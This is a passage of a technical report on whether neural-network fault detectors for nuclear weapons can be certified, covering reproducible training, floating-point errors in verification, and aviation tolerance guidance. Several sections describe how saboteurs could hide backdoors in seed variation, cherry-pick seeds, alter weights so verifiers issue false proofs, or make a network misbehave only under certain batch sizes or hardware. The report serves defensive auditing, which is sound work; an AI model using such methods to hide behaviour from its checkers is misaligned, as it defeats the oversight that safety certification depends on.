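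In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of random seeds from that of nondeterministic software. They trained one set of networks with varying seeds on deterministic software, and another with fixed seeds on ordinary software. Pairs of ResNet-50 networks from the first set disagreed on 14.89 per cent of test images on average, and pairs from the second set on 14.68 per cent. Varying the seeds on ordinary software increased the disagreement little or not at all. Average accuracy was 76.6 per cent in every case, with a standard deviation of at most 0.1 points.

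By comparison, the 8-bit version of ResNet-50 that Rane tested changed about 4 per cent of decisions. Retraining therefore changes far more decisions than converting a finished network to 8-bit does, even when the developer fixes every seed.

Results varied most between training runs for rare cases. Zhuang and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of celebrities to recognise an attribute that few of the men had. How often it missed the attribute varied 4.6 times as much between runs for men as for the whole data set. Most fault detectors learn from data with few faults, so retraining one might change its decisions most on faults.

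Zhuang and colleagues also tested Google's TPU, which executes instructions in a fixed order. With fixed seeds, accuracy did not vary. However, when they put all 50,000 training images into one batch and changed only the order of the images, the trained networks made different predictions. The order should not matter mathematically, but it changed how the chip rounded the gradient.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

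If retrained networks differed only in harmless ways, the independent team could accept one that scored as well as the original. Jordan's results give some support to the view that the differences are harmless. Much of the variation in test scores comes from the particular images in the test set, and the networks performed almost equally well on the wider population of similar images.

That reassurance covers only inputs that resemble the training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their seeds. All scored close to 75.9 per cent on the standard test, with a spread of about 0.11 points. Their scores varied much more on stress tests with unfamiliar kinds of images. Networks trained on retinal photographs likewise diverged on images from a type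 of camera absent from the training data.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many networks that do equally well on the usual tests. The data do not determine which network results, so its behavior in new conditions depends on chance. A weapon must stay safe in fires, crashes and other abnormal environments. Developers have little data on these environments, and two networks with equal test scores could respond differently in them.

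Recent studies of language models also find that average results are stable across random seeds, while individual runs or test scores vary more. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) added nine new seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Most of the runs developed similarly, but a few were outliers. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a model with three billion weights had average scores between 54.0 and 54.5, but their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points.

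*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a smaller change, in which the researchers repeated only the last tenth of a model's training, with three different sets of data. The average score stayed between 55.5 and 55.7, but the score on one set of common-sense questions ranged from 63.1 to 64.8.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular task, can vary more. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the choice of 1,000 test questions was expected to shift results by 3.4 points either way, and changing only the seed produced about twice that variation. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives an example of two models, trained with different seeds, that are both 60 per cent accurate but agree on only 20 per cent of their predictions. This is the least agreement possible, because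 two models with that accuracy must both be right on at least 20 per cent of questions.

This variation can hide sabotage. If untampered runs disagree on 15 per cent of inputs, a team comparing them could not pick out a backdoor that changes the decision on only a handful. Only an exact match between the weights would rule out such a backdoor.

### Training that repeats bit for bit

Fixed seeds are not enough to guarantee the same weights on ordinary GPU software. In *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), fully seeded runs of the same configuration differed by up to about 0.02 nats, and the order of addition on the GPU could determine whether some runs stalled.

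According to *DASH* (2026), deterministic training, which removes this variation, is becoming standard practice for large models in industry, partly because an exact repeat helps engineers find out why a run failed. Replacing the atomic additions in attention's backward pass with additions in a fixed order can reduce throughput by up to 37.9 per cent. *DASH* describes a schedule that makes the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. Yang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4's training software instead gives each of the GPU's processors its own buffer for gradients and adds up the buffers in a fixed order.

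Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model learns from answers it generates itself, so one changed token in an answer changes the training data. Often, one program generates the answers and another trains the model, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The kernels in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* make the two programs agree bit for bit, even when they split the model across different numbers of GPUs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that SGLang's developers have also achieved fully reproducible reinforcement learning, and calls bit-exactness for large models a "tractable engineering problem".

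Open-1B, a language model from the company Gensyn, is designed so that its training can be repeated on other types of chip as well. Donaghy and colleagues trained its 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 GPUs for 27.8 days. Their library, RepOps, has a similar aim to RepDL. It fixes the order of every sum and always rounds multiplications and additions separately. It also replaces numbers extremely close to zero with zero on every chip, because Apple's GPUs do so. The order of the training data doesn't depend on the number of machines. The run stopped and restarted several times, and the team checked each restart by repeating some earlier steps and comparing hashes.

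On the full cluster, ordinary PyTorch processed 5.2 times as many tokens per second as the reproducible run, or about 6.7 times as many when that run also calculated a hash at every step. These figures understate the slowdown from reproducibility, because Open-1B did most of its arithmetic in 8-bit integers while the PyTorch version used bfloat16. With bfloat16 in both, PyTorch was 12.2 times as fast on a single machine with eight GPUs. Partly because of the slowdown, the team trained Open-1B on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, which scored higher on average.

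### Checking a run one step at a time

Donaghy and colleagues published a hash of the training state for every step of Open-1B, along with the data, the code and a full copy of the model every 100 steps. To check a step, an auditor starts from the state before it and replays the work of all 48 GPUs on one machine, one GPU at a time. The program adds the gradients in the same order as the cluster did, updates the weights and compares the resulting hash with the published one. If all 80,957 steps pass, the final weights must have come from the declared starting point and data.

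One GPU working at the cluster's per-GPU speed would need 48 × 27.8 days, or more than three and a half years, to replay the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check different steps. A weapons team could not share classified data with volunteers, but it could repeat the run in about four weeks with a cluster like the developer's.

Checking a random sample of steps would take less computation but would protect poorly against sabotage. A few poisoned examples could fit into a single step. If the team checked 1,000 of the 80,957 steps, it would have about a 1.2 per cent chance of checking the poisoned one. Donaghy and colleagues raise a similar objection to older methods of verifying training, which give only probabilistic evidence and could miss a small amount of added data.

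Auditors can check training without making every chip calculate identically. Badash and colleagues describe an earlier scheme in which the developer rounds intermediate results and records the rounding decisions, so that an auditor can follow them on different hardware. These records need a lot of storage. Badash and colleagues' own simulator avoids them by reproducing the original GPU's arithmetic, but so far only for matrix multiplications.

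A small network needs none of these methods. Pham and colleagues note that running all of the training on a single processor thread makes it completely deterministic, though for many networks this would take months or years. The fault detectors that would fit most easily under the Air Force's manual have perhaps 20,000 or 30,000 weights, and training one this way might take only hours. An independent team that used the same processor, compiler and libraries as the developer should get exactly the same weights.

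### What a match would prove

An exact match would show that the declared data, code and seed produce the delivered weights, and that nobody altered the weights afterwards or trained the network on undisclosed examples. Testing the network could not show this, because a tester would have to guess the input that triggers a backdoor.

A match would not show that the declared data are sound. If a saboteur had mislabelled some examples before the developer handed over the data, the team would reproduce the damage. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their audit only shows an auditor what went into a model and doesn't remove its biases. The team would have to inspect the data separately, which is easier than inspecting weights but still difficult for a large collection. A compromised training library could also produce the same bad weights for both the developer and the team.

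Matching weights would not show that the network behaves well. If the original network fails in a fire, a retrained network with the same weights will fail in the same way. The team would still have to test and analyse the network as if they knew nothing about how its weights were produced.

The choice of seed creates a less obvious weakness. Since equally accurate networks disagree on many individual inputs, a malicious developer could train honestly with many seeds and deliver the network that makes a particular mistake. If one run in 20 made that mistake, 20 attempts would produce at least one such network with a probability of

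1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 per cent

and the delivered network would pass an exact retraining check. The program office could prevent this by letting the independent team choose the seed after the developer has frozen the data and code. An honest developer would then lose the chance to train several networks and keep the best, unless the selection rule was also fixed in advance and the team repeated every run.

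## Does a proof about the analysed network hold for the fielded one?

Retraining can show where a network's weights came from, but the independent team still has to find out how the network behaves. It can test the network on examples or use a verifier, a program that tries to prove a statement about every input in a given range. Either way, the team examines one version of the network. The team's conclusions apply to the fielded version only if rounding differences can't overturn them.

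### What a verifier proves

Proofs about neural networks most often concern robustness, which means that no input within a small distance of a given input changes the decision. Such a proof would cover sensor noise up to that distance.

For the textbook unit, the proof is short. The readings 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 give a sum of 0.87, and the unit reports a fault when the sum exceeds 0. If each reading can move by up to 0.01, the sum can fall by at most

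0.01 × (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.9) = 0.014

so it stays at or above 0.856, and the unit reports a fault for every input in the range.

Larger networks are much harder to verify. A ReLU unit either passes its sum on or replaces it with zero, so 300 units have 2^300 possible combinations of these two states. A complete verifier will determine whether a property holds if it has enough time. An incomplete verifier calculates conservative bounds instead, which is faster but sometimes doesn't show whether the property holds.

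*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a standard set of problems based on 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has only 300 units, yet the original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed just under two minutes for each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the latest round, which again compared tools on speed and the size of network they can handle.

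Most of these tools assume that the network computes with real numbers, which can have unlimited digits. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists five of the seven tools ranked in the 2025 competition, including the winner, among the verifiers that make this assumption throughout. The developers of PyRAT, which came third, say that it accounts for floating-point rounding.

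### Proofs that failed for the running program

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that a proof that assumes real-number arithmetic can be false for the program that runs in floating point. They applied the complete verifier MIPVerify to two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for small colour photographs. They dimmed each picture until the verifier could only just prove the decision robust, then searched for a nearby picture that the running program classified differently.

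They tried 64 pictures on each of five PyTorch implementations of the same network and found such a counterexample in 82 of the 320 cases. A fast convolution method with larger rounding errors failed on 32 of the 64 pictures, while another GPU method failed on 8.

CROWN, an incomplete verifier, did better because its bounds are conservative, and it certified none of the dimmed digits. However, Jia and Rinard could still make it produce a false proof by choosing the network's weights themselves.

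Murray found the same pattern in a certifier that calculates with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. For ordinarily trained networks, a search found false certificates only when the permitted change to the input was about two millionths or less, which is smaller than the distances people normally use. When Murray altered the weights to make rounding errors larger, the search found 24 false certificates on one network, 204 on a second and 370 on a third, or between 0.25 and 7.9 per cent of those issued. All three altered networks stayed within two percentage points of their original accuracy.

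These results suggest that rounding is a small problem if the network's developer is honest and a larger one if somebody may have tampered with the weights. An NSATE team assumes that any mistakes are honest, so it could take some reassurance from these results, but an NSCCA team could not.

### Networks that behave differently in different environments

A network can be made to behave normally in one computing environment and wrongly in another, without any change to its files or inputs. This case should worry an NSCCA team most. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) altered a digit classifier in this way. It classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in some environments and 0.11 per cent in others.

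They then used eight well-known verifiers, in ten set-ups, to check the altered networks on 100 images. A verifier passed only if it certified none of the images.

| What the hidden behaviour depended on | Set-ups that failed |
|---|---|
| Number format | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest case | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder case | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest case | 10 of 10 |

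The hardest case is partly hypothetical, because none of the eight environments the team tried triggered the hidden behaviour. The other three networks did misbehave in at least one real environment. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should catch the hardest case anyway, since nobody can easily list every order of addition a complex system might use.

More precise arithmetic inside the verifier would not help. Many verifiers track a lower and an upper bound on each result and round both outwards to be safe. If a verifier sums 256, 1 and 1 in bfloat16 and adds the two 1s first, both bounds are exactly 258, the true total. A program that adds from left to right returns 256, so the proven bounds are correct for the exact sum but do not hold for the program.

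### Leaving a margin for rounding

One remedy is to require a proof with room to spare. Suppose the proof shows that, in exact arithmetic, the best score beats every other by at least m for all inputs in the range. Suppose also that rounding moves each score by at most e. In the worst case the best score falls by e and a rival rises by e, which leaves a gap of

m − 2e

The decision therefore holds whenever m exceeds 2e. If m is 0.01 and e is 0.001, the gap is still at least 0.008. If e is 0.006, the decision may well be right, but the proof no longer guarantees it. A detector that compares one score with a fixed threshold needs only m greater than e, because only the score can shift.

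A team that measures the gap on a running network, instead of proving it in exact arithmetic, needs a larger gap, one that exceeds 4e. Rounding may already have made the measured gap 2e wider than the exact gap, and on a different chip it could make the gap 2e narrower than the exact one.

Murray turned this argument into a practical check with a machine-checked proof. It certifies an input if

measured gap − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

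for every rival class. Here ε is the distance the input may move and L limits how fast the gap can change as it moves. E₁ limits the effect of rounding on the gap at the tested input, and E₂ does the same for every other input in the range.

### How tight the bounds are

The difficulty is finding a small enough e. For a sum of n products, the standard worst-case bound on the error is

((1 + u)^n − 1) × the sum of the products' sizes, ignoring their signs

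where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding (the bound leaves out a negligible term for extremely small numbers). In single precision, u is about 0.00000006, so for 4,096 terms the bound is about 0.024 per cent of that sum. In FP16 it is about 6.4 times the sum, which is useless.

The bound holds for any order of addition, so a margin based on it remains valid when the batch size or chip changes, provided the new hardware rounds each operation as the IEEE 754 standard requires. Tensor Cores don't round this way, and Murray leaves such hardware to future work.

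Errors from one layer also pass through all the later ones, and worst-case bounds assume that every layer amplifies them as much as it can. *LAMP* (2026) notes that the resulting bounds grow exponentially with depth, and therefore concentrates on controlling the error of each step. *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (2024) calculated bounds for an 18-layer image network in fixed-point arithmetic, but abandoned the method because the bounds grew too wide.

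Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, compared four types of GPU and found that measured differences in language models were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case bounds for the same operations. The differences did not build up noticeably from layer to layer. But these measurements do not guarantee that differences will always be this small, and Yao and colleagues consider it impractical to carry the guaranteed bounds through a whole deep network.

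For small networks, the guaranteed bounds can be tight enough. *A Framework for Semi-Automatic Precision and Accuracy Analysis* (2020) describes a tool that bounded the error of a two-layer control network in a fraction of a second. Murray's networks are larger, most with 8 to 12 hidden layers of up to 512 units. The table gives the share of test inputs certified in single precision. The last column shows the share when extra measurements from a double-precision run are used to tighten the bounds.

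| Network's task | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Clothing | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| Small colour photographs | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| Particle physics | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

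Allowing for rounding only slightly reduces the number of inputs that the method certifies, except for the photographs, whose inputs are large compared with the change that the certificate permits. In double precision there was no reduction, and in FP16 the method certified no inputs. The check takes a few milliseconds per input on a laptop. It also rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, including those for the altered networks.

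The margin method should therefore be feasible for a fault detector with a few tens of thousands of weights, if it uses ReLU and runs in single or double precision, but it is not feasible for a large language model.

### Verifying the exact program

The team could instead verify the arithmetic that the weapon's computer will perform. The proof would then need no margin, because it would cover the rounded outputs directly.

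Rounding can break properties that look obvious. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a sigmoid substitute that divides its input x by 1 + |x|. In exact arithmetic, a larger input never gives a smaller output. In single precision, raising the input from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to 0.93749994.

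General-purpose C verifiers can in principle detect this, and they would suit the generated C code described earlier. Manino and colleagues tried eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code, the largest with 170,000 weights. On average, the tools answered 11 per cent of the problems correctly and 3 per cent wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. They have improved since 2023, though not steadily.

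Integer networks may be easier to verify exactly. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) proves that, for the usual kind of property, the problem stays in NP, the same broad class of difficulty as for real numbers. Practical tools may therefore be possible, but the proof doesn't provide one, and problems in NP can still take far too long to solve.

The team would also have to check that the verifier analysed the right network. *TorchLean* (2026) points out that verifiers usually analyse an exported copy, and each conversion can change the network's meaning. Its system uses the same definition to run and verify a network. In the 2025 competition, some tools reported outputs that differed from those of the reference software, so the organisers recalculated the outputs themselves instead of using the tools' figures.

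*VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), a new version of the standard language for verification problems, lets a verifier treat a network as a function of real numbers only if the query's author explicitly allows it. A certifier could then tell from the query which kind of proof the team had obtained.

*Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It explores hardware that calculates with real numbers to whatever precision is necessary, so that an ordinary proof would apply directly. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is funding the work, which is still at an early stage.

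### Fixing the environment

Bit-exact inference makes verification easier because it leaves only one order of addition to consider. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are correct for a running sum if the verifier uses the program's fixed order of addition and number format. They conclude that the bounds would hold for a whole network if the verifier also followed the environment's rounding rules. If the order is unknown or can vary, the verifier has to find the orders that give the largest and smallest results, a problem they suspect is intractable in general.

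Determinism alone is not enough, because the team must also know the fixed order of operations. The team can read this order from the loops in generated C code. For a closed library such as cuBLAS, somebody would have to reconstruct the order, and the team would need a verifier that can follow it, which Szász and colleagues did not build.

A proof of this kind would also stop applying when the configuration changed. If the team moved the network to another chip, they would have to repeat the proof unless the new chip produced the same bits.

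### What a passed test shows

Tests have the same limitation as proofs. If outputs depend on the batch size or the chip, a passed test is evidence about the configuration tested.

In an extreme example, one of the networks that Szász and colleagues altered scored 98.11 per cent in PyTorch on a GPU when it processed images ten at a time and 0.11 per cent when it processed them singly. A laboratory that tested it in batches of ten would have passed it, but it would have failed in a weapon that handled one input at a time, even though its weights still matched their certified hash. This is a strong reason to test with the fielded batch size as well as on production-equivalent hardware, which the Air Force requires.

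Almost no decisions changed in single precision, which suggests that a test result for an honest network usually carries over. The team can strengthen this evidence by recording the score gaps as well as the decisions. Any case with a measured gap above 4e will get the same decision in every configuration that the bound covers, so only the remaining cases need retesting when the configuration changes.

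### Replaying failures and comparing bits

With a bit-exact network, one run of each test case is enough, and the team can reproduce any failure with only the input, any stored state and a record of the configuration. It can then inspect each layer to find where the calculation went wrong.

Without bit-exactness, a rare failure can be hard to reproduce. In the Richard Feynman experiment, only 8 of the 1,000 answers gave his birthplace as "New York City". If that answer had been the failure under investigation, and each run had independently had a 0.8 per cent chance of producing it, engineers would have needed about 373 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it again.

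Bit-exact reproducibility helps even more with regression testing, which checks that a change has not disturbed anything else. If developers update another program on the weapon's computer, the team can rerun 10,000 recorded cases and compare hashes of the outputs with the old ones. The network should not have changed, so a single different bit shows that the update affected its calculation. If outputs normally vary between runs, the team will miss any change smaller than its tolerance.

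Yao and colleagues measured how much a saboteur could do within such a tolerance. They tried to change a network's final decision by altering its intermediate results, keeping each alteration within the permitted error. When the tolerances were guaranteed worst-case bounds, they succeeded in 15 to 59 per cent of attempts on a text classifier, depending on how close the target class already was. When the tolerances were based on measured differences between GPUs, they never succeeded, even after tripling them. An exact comparison would leave no room for such changes in the cases the team reran.

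Comparing bits helps only when the outputs are supposed to stay the same. If the developers correct the weights, almost every score will change, and the comparison can't show whether the correction is safe. The team would have to compare decisions instead, investigate each one that changed, and repeat any proof, because the original applied only to the old weights.

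## What do civil regulators accept in place of bit-for-bit identity?

Comparing decisions instead of bits means deciding how much change to accept. Civil aviation regulators face the same question, because developers usually train a network on GPUs and then run it on a simpler computer in the aircraft. Their guidance allows the two versions to differ at the bit level if the developer states in advance how far the outputs can differ and then shows that they stay within that tolerance.

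### The guidance and its status

None of the main documents is a binding rule yet. The most detailed is a concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Its second issue, from March 2024, covers networks that assist people or work alongside them. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue that adds advanced automation, where a person may not be present, and took comments on it until 12 August.

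EASA is also turning the second issue into regulation, partly to meet the requirements of the European Union's AI Act. It published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period closed in March and that EASA had still not published its responses in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The first proposal covers only systems that assist or cooperate with people, so it would probably not cover a fault detector that issued a Safing Command by itself.

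The United States Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no equivalent rules, but its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out a strategy. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and will approve the fixed kind first. The FAA and each developer agree on the necessary evidence in a document called an issue paper. Collins Aerospace obtained one for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots.

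The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, reports about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a plan to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft due by 31 December 2026.

All of this work is limited to less critical functions. Aviation engineers grade software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. The Collins network is level D because the pilot makes the decision. The draft standard covers nothing above level C, and EASA will not initially accept networks at levels A or B. A program that can issue or block a Safing Command would presumably rank above level C, so civil regulators would not currently accept a neural network in that role,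 whatever tolerance it met.

### A frozen model and its copy

After training, the developer freezes the network by removing the parts used only for training and turning the weights into constants. EASA then expects the developer to document the finished model and convert it into a program for the aircraft's computer.

Valot and colleagues, who work for Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, interpret what EASA and the draft standard require of this conversion. The description must be unambiguous, so that an engineer can write the aircraft's program from it without referring to the training software. The program must preserve the description's meaning, which the developer can show in either of two ways:

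| | Exact replication | Replication within a tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| What must hold | The program's outputs equal the trained network's for every test input | The program still meets every accuracy requirement that the trained network met |
| What the developer must specify | Number formats, the order of operations, rounding, the compiler and the hardware | The accuracy requirements and the largest difference in output that they allow |
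| What the developer tests | Whether the outputs are equal | Whether any difference exceeds the limit |
| Main drawback | The program has to imitate one version of the training software | The trained network has to be more accurate than required |

Even exact replication is weaker than behavioural identity, because Valot and colleagues define it only over the test inputs. Two programs could match on the whole test set and still differ on an input outside it.

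EASA asks a developer who relies on tolerances to identify every conversion step and the tools that perform it, and to assess differences between the training computer and the aircraft's computer, such as different mathematics libraries. The developer must also rerun the test set on the converted network and explain any change in performance. Further tests cover sensor noise and adverse conditions such as snow or fog.

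EASA accepts some changes to the arithmetic if their effects stay within the tolerances. Its examples include fixed-point numbers and Winograd convolution, a fast method that needs fewer multiplications. Such methods round differently, and a fast convolution method produced the most counterexamples in Jia and Rinard's tests of verified networks.

A developer who verifies all of the network's properties on the aircraft's own computer does not have to analyse how that computer differs from the training computer. The Air Force similarly requires the final check to be performed on production-equivalent hardware.

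If the aircraft later gets a different computer, EASA expects the developer to meet all the implementation objectives again, but most of the evidence about the data and the training remains valid. The Air Force's re-hosting rule likewise calls for a new check focused on the effects of the change.

Civil guidance does not fully cover GPUs either. EASA considers its existing hardware guidance sufficient for FPGAs and custom chips but not for GPUs, partly because of their "non-deterministic pipelining". The presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE describes treating graphics processors "as random hardware", which presumably means assessing how often they fail by chance. That would not cover a new chip that rounds differently, because the difference recurs whenever the chip repeats the calculation.

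### A tolerance test on one output

The tolerance of 0.008 for the network that estimates an aircraft's weight comes from its accuracy requirements. For example, the trained network's average error was 0.053, and its designers would accept 0.07. If the aircraft's computer never shifts an output by more than 0.017, the average error cannot exceed

0.053 + 0.017 = 0.07

Valot and colleagues repeated this kind of calculation for eight requirements and used the strictest limit. That limit came from the requirement on R², the share of the variation in the true weights that the network accounts for. The trained network's R² was 0.841 and had to be at least 0.83, which gave the tolerance of 0.008.

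Suppose the trained network returns 0.500 for one test case and the aircraft's program returns 0.506. The difference of 0.006 is within the tolerance, so the case passes. An output of 0.509 would fail. In practice, the single-precision program on an embedded processor never differed from the original by more than 0.0000007.

A pass does not show that the difference stays below 0.008 for other inputs. Even if the 4,288 test cases are a random sample of what the network will meet in service, passing all of them shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.07 per cent. At ten inputs a second, that rate would allow about 600 failures a day. Valot and colleagues acknowledge that the test set may not be sufficient. They suggest either sampling the inputs specially to put an upper limit on the probability of a larger difference, or proving that none can occur.

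The test also does not show that decisions stay the same. Suppose the aircraft warned the crew whenever the estimate exceeded 0.503. In the example, the aircraft's program would give a warning and the trained network would not, even though the case passed the test.

For classifiers, Valot and colleagues shift the scores by the tolerance in the most harmful direction and count how many decisions would still be right. If the fault detector that labelled 9,700 of 10,000 cases correctly needs to get only 9,600 right, its developer could choose a tolerance wide enough to make 100 correct decisions wrong. All 100 could be missed faults, because the requirement does not restrict which decisions change.

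The limit of 0.008 also depends on how the differences relate to the network's existing errors. If the network's error in one case is e and the aircraft's computer shifts the output by d, the squared error becomes

(e + d)² = e² + 2ed + d²

To limit the middle term, Valot and colleagues use the network's average signed error, which has a size of 0.017 because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. This works if the shifts are unrelated to the errors, which is a reasonable assumption for rounding. If every shift moved the output further from the truth, nothing would cancel, and the calculation would need the average size of the errors, 0.053. Shifts of 0.008 would then reduce R² to about 0.81, below the required 0.83, even though every output was within tolerance. A tolerance of about 0.003 would meet the R² requirement even in this case.

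Rounding is very unlikely to push every output in the harmful direction, but a saboteur could do so deliberately. An NSATE team might therefore accept the wider tolerance, while an NSCCA team would need the narrower one.

### Giving a network file an exact meaning

Developers usually describe the frozen network in a standard file format, most often ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange). How closely two programs written from the same file will agree depends on how much the description specifies. Valot and colleagues define four levels, each of which includes everything in the level before:

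| Level | What the description adds | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mathematical formula for each operation | Number formats |
| 1 | Number formats, and what happens when a result is too large for them | The order of additions |
| 2 | The order of every elementary operation, and the approximations for functions such as the exponential | Fused operations and extra digits in the processor |
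| 3 | The processor's registers and arithmetic units, and the rounding rule | Nothing, if the program follows the description |

The earlier bfloat16 sum of 256, 1 and 1 shows why the description has to include the order of addition. At level 1, a program that returns 256 and one that returns 258 both follow the description, so an independent team can't call either one wrong, or tell whether an engineer chose the order innocently or to change a decision. If the description specifies addition from left to right, 258 is an error.

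ONNX roughly reaches level 0. Valot and colleagues found that its definitions of some operations lack critical details, and that it doesn't define what happens when a number is too large for its format. *VNN-LIB 2.0* describes the same problem for verification tools, which can't prove anything about a network unless its file has an exact meaning. ONNX also keeps changing, so a certified description would have to name the version of each operation it uses.

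A working group called SONNX has started to define a safety-related profile of ONNX, meaning a version of the format with more precise definitions. The idea goes back at least to 2023, when Gauffriau and colleagues reported that a group had formed to propose an ONNX profile for aeronautics. They had extended another format, NNEF, to describe how a network runs as well as what it calculates, including how processor cores divide the work and when they exchange results. A profile that made only the mathematics precise would remove many ambiguities, but to produce matching bits it would also have to specify the order of operations and the rounding.

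A precise format would not guarantee a correct file. The tools that export a network from its training software can leave out details, which the tools that generate code then fill in. Valot and colleagues always had to modify the exported file, because the code generators supported only some of ONNX's operations. An independent team would have to review each change or rely on a qualified conversion tool.

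### Medical devices and nuclear power

The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came close to requiring determinism in a 2019 discussion paper on AI in medical software. It defined a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. Read literally, the definition would exclude a network whose weights never change but whose output depends on the batch size. However, the FDA meant to separate fixed algorithms from those that continue to learn, and it did not discuss rounding in the paper.

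The FDA has since focused on controlling changes. In 2022, Congress gave it explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans, and the agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what their effects could be. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This approach would be hard to use under the Air Force's rules, because a program office may field only certified configurations, and changed weights would make a new configuration.

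Nuclear power regulation is closer to the Air Force's position. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review standard for the NuScale small reactor includes predictability and repeatability among the basic design principles for digital safety systems. Reviewers check that a given set of input signals produces the same outputs within a defined response time. However, the standard was for conventional control systems, for which matching outputs are much easier to achieve.

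### Could a tolerance work for a nuclear weapon?

The Department of Energy already sets numerical limits for accidental detonation, so nuclear surety does not rule them out. A tolerance would also help when a chip goes out of production, because the program office could accept harmless changes in the last digits.

But surety standards also require protection against deliberate acts. A failure rate describes chance events, whereas an attacker can supply the input that triggers a backdoor, however rare that input is. The first edition of the civil aviation standard excludes information security from its scope. The committee approved a separate group on the subject in July 2025.

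Tolerances based on accuracy requirements are also far looser than rounding requires. The limit of 0.008 for the weight estimator is more than 10,000 times the largest difference that Valot and colleagues measured in single precision. A saboteur could use that slack to move borderline cases across a threshold. The independent team could reduce it by basing the tolerance on measured rounding differences. Tolerances set this way stopped every attack that Yao and colleagues tried. However, even a very small tolerance would allow some decisions to change, and a saboteur might try other attacks.

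A tolerance would be easier to justify during development than after certification. The developer could use one to show that the weapon's program is an adequate copy of the trained network. The independent team would then treat that program as the authoritative version, and analyse and test it on the weapon's own type of computer. The team could also repeat the conversion from the trained weights and check that the result matched the delivered file bit for bit, which would expose any change a saboteur made after conversion. The program the team analysed would already contain any numerical error from the conversion, and the fielded copies would still have to match that program exactly.

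## If a network were fully deterministic, could it be certified?

Suppose a developer has removed every source of variation from a fault detector that can trigger a Safing Command. The network has about 28,000 integer weights, runs as a C program with fixed loops, and returns the same bits every time on any processor. The independent team can check that each fielded copy exactly matches the analysed program, so the detector should meet the Air Force's rules on identity and determinism. Many of the manual's other rules concern whether people can understand the software and show what it will do. The table lists five of them.

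| Paragraph | What it asks for | Does determinism help? |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4.3.1 ("should") | Source code that people can read and audit | Slightly, because an auditor can replay any decision |
| 8.2.1.1 and 8.2.3 ("shall") | Safety requirements traced down to the lowest unit of the software | No |
| 8.2.8 ("shall") | A single purpose for the lowest-level components that send Critical Signals | No |
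| 8.15.1 ("shall") | No unused code | Slightly, because test results are repeatable |
| 4.6.4 ("shall") | Only authorised functions, "and nothing else" | Yes, especially if the team can test every input |

### Can anyone read and trace the network?

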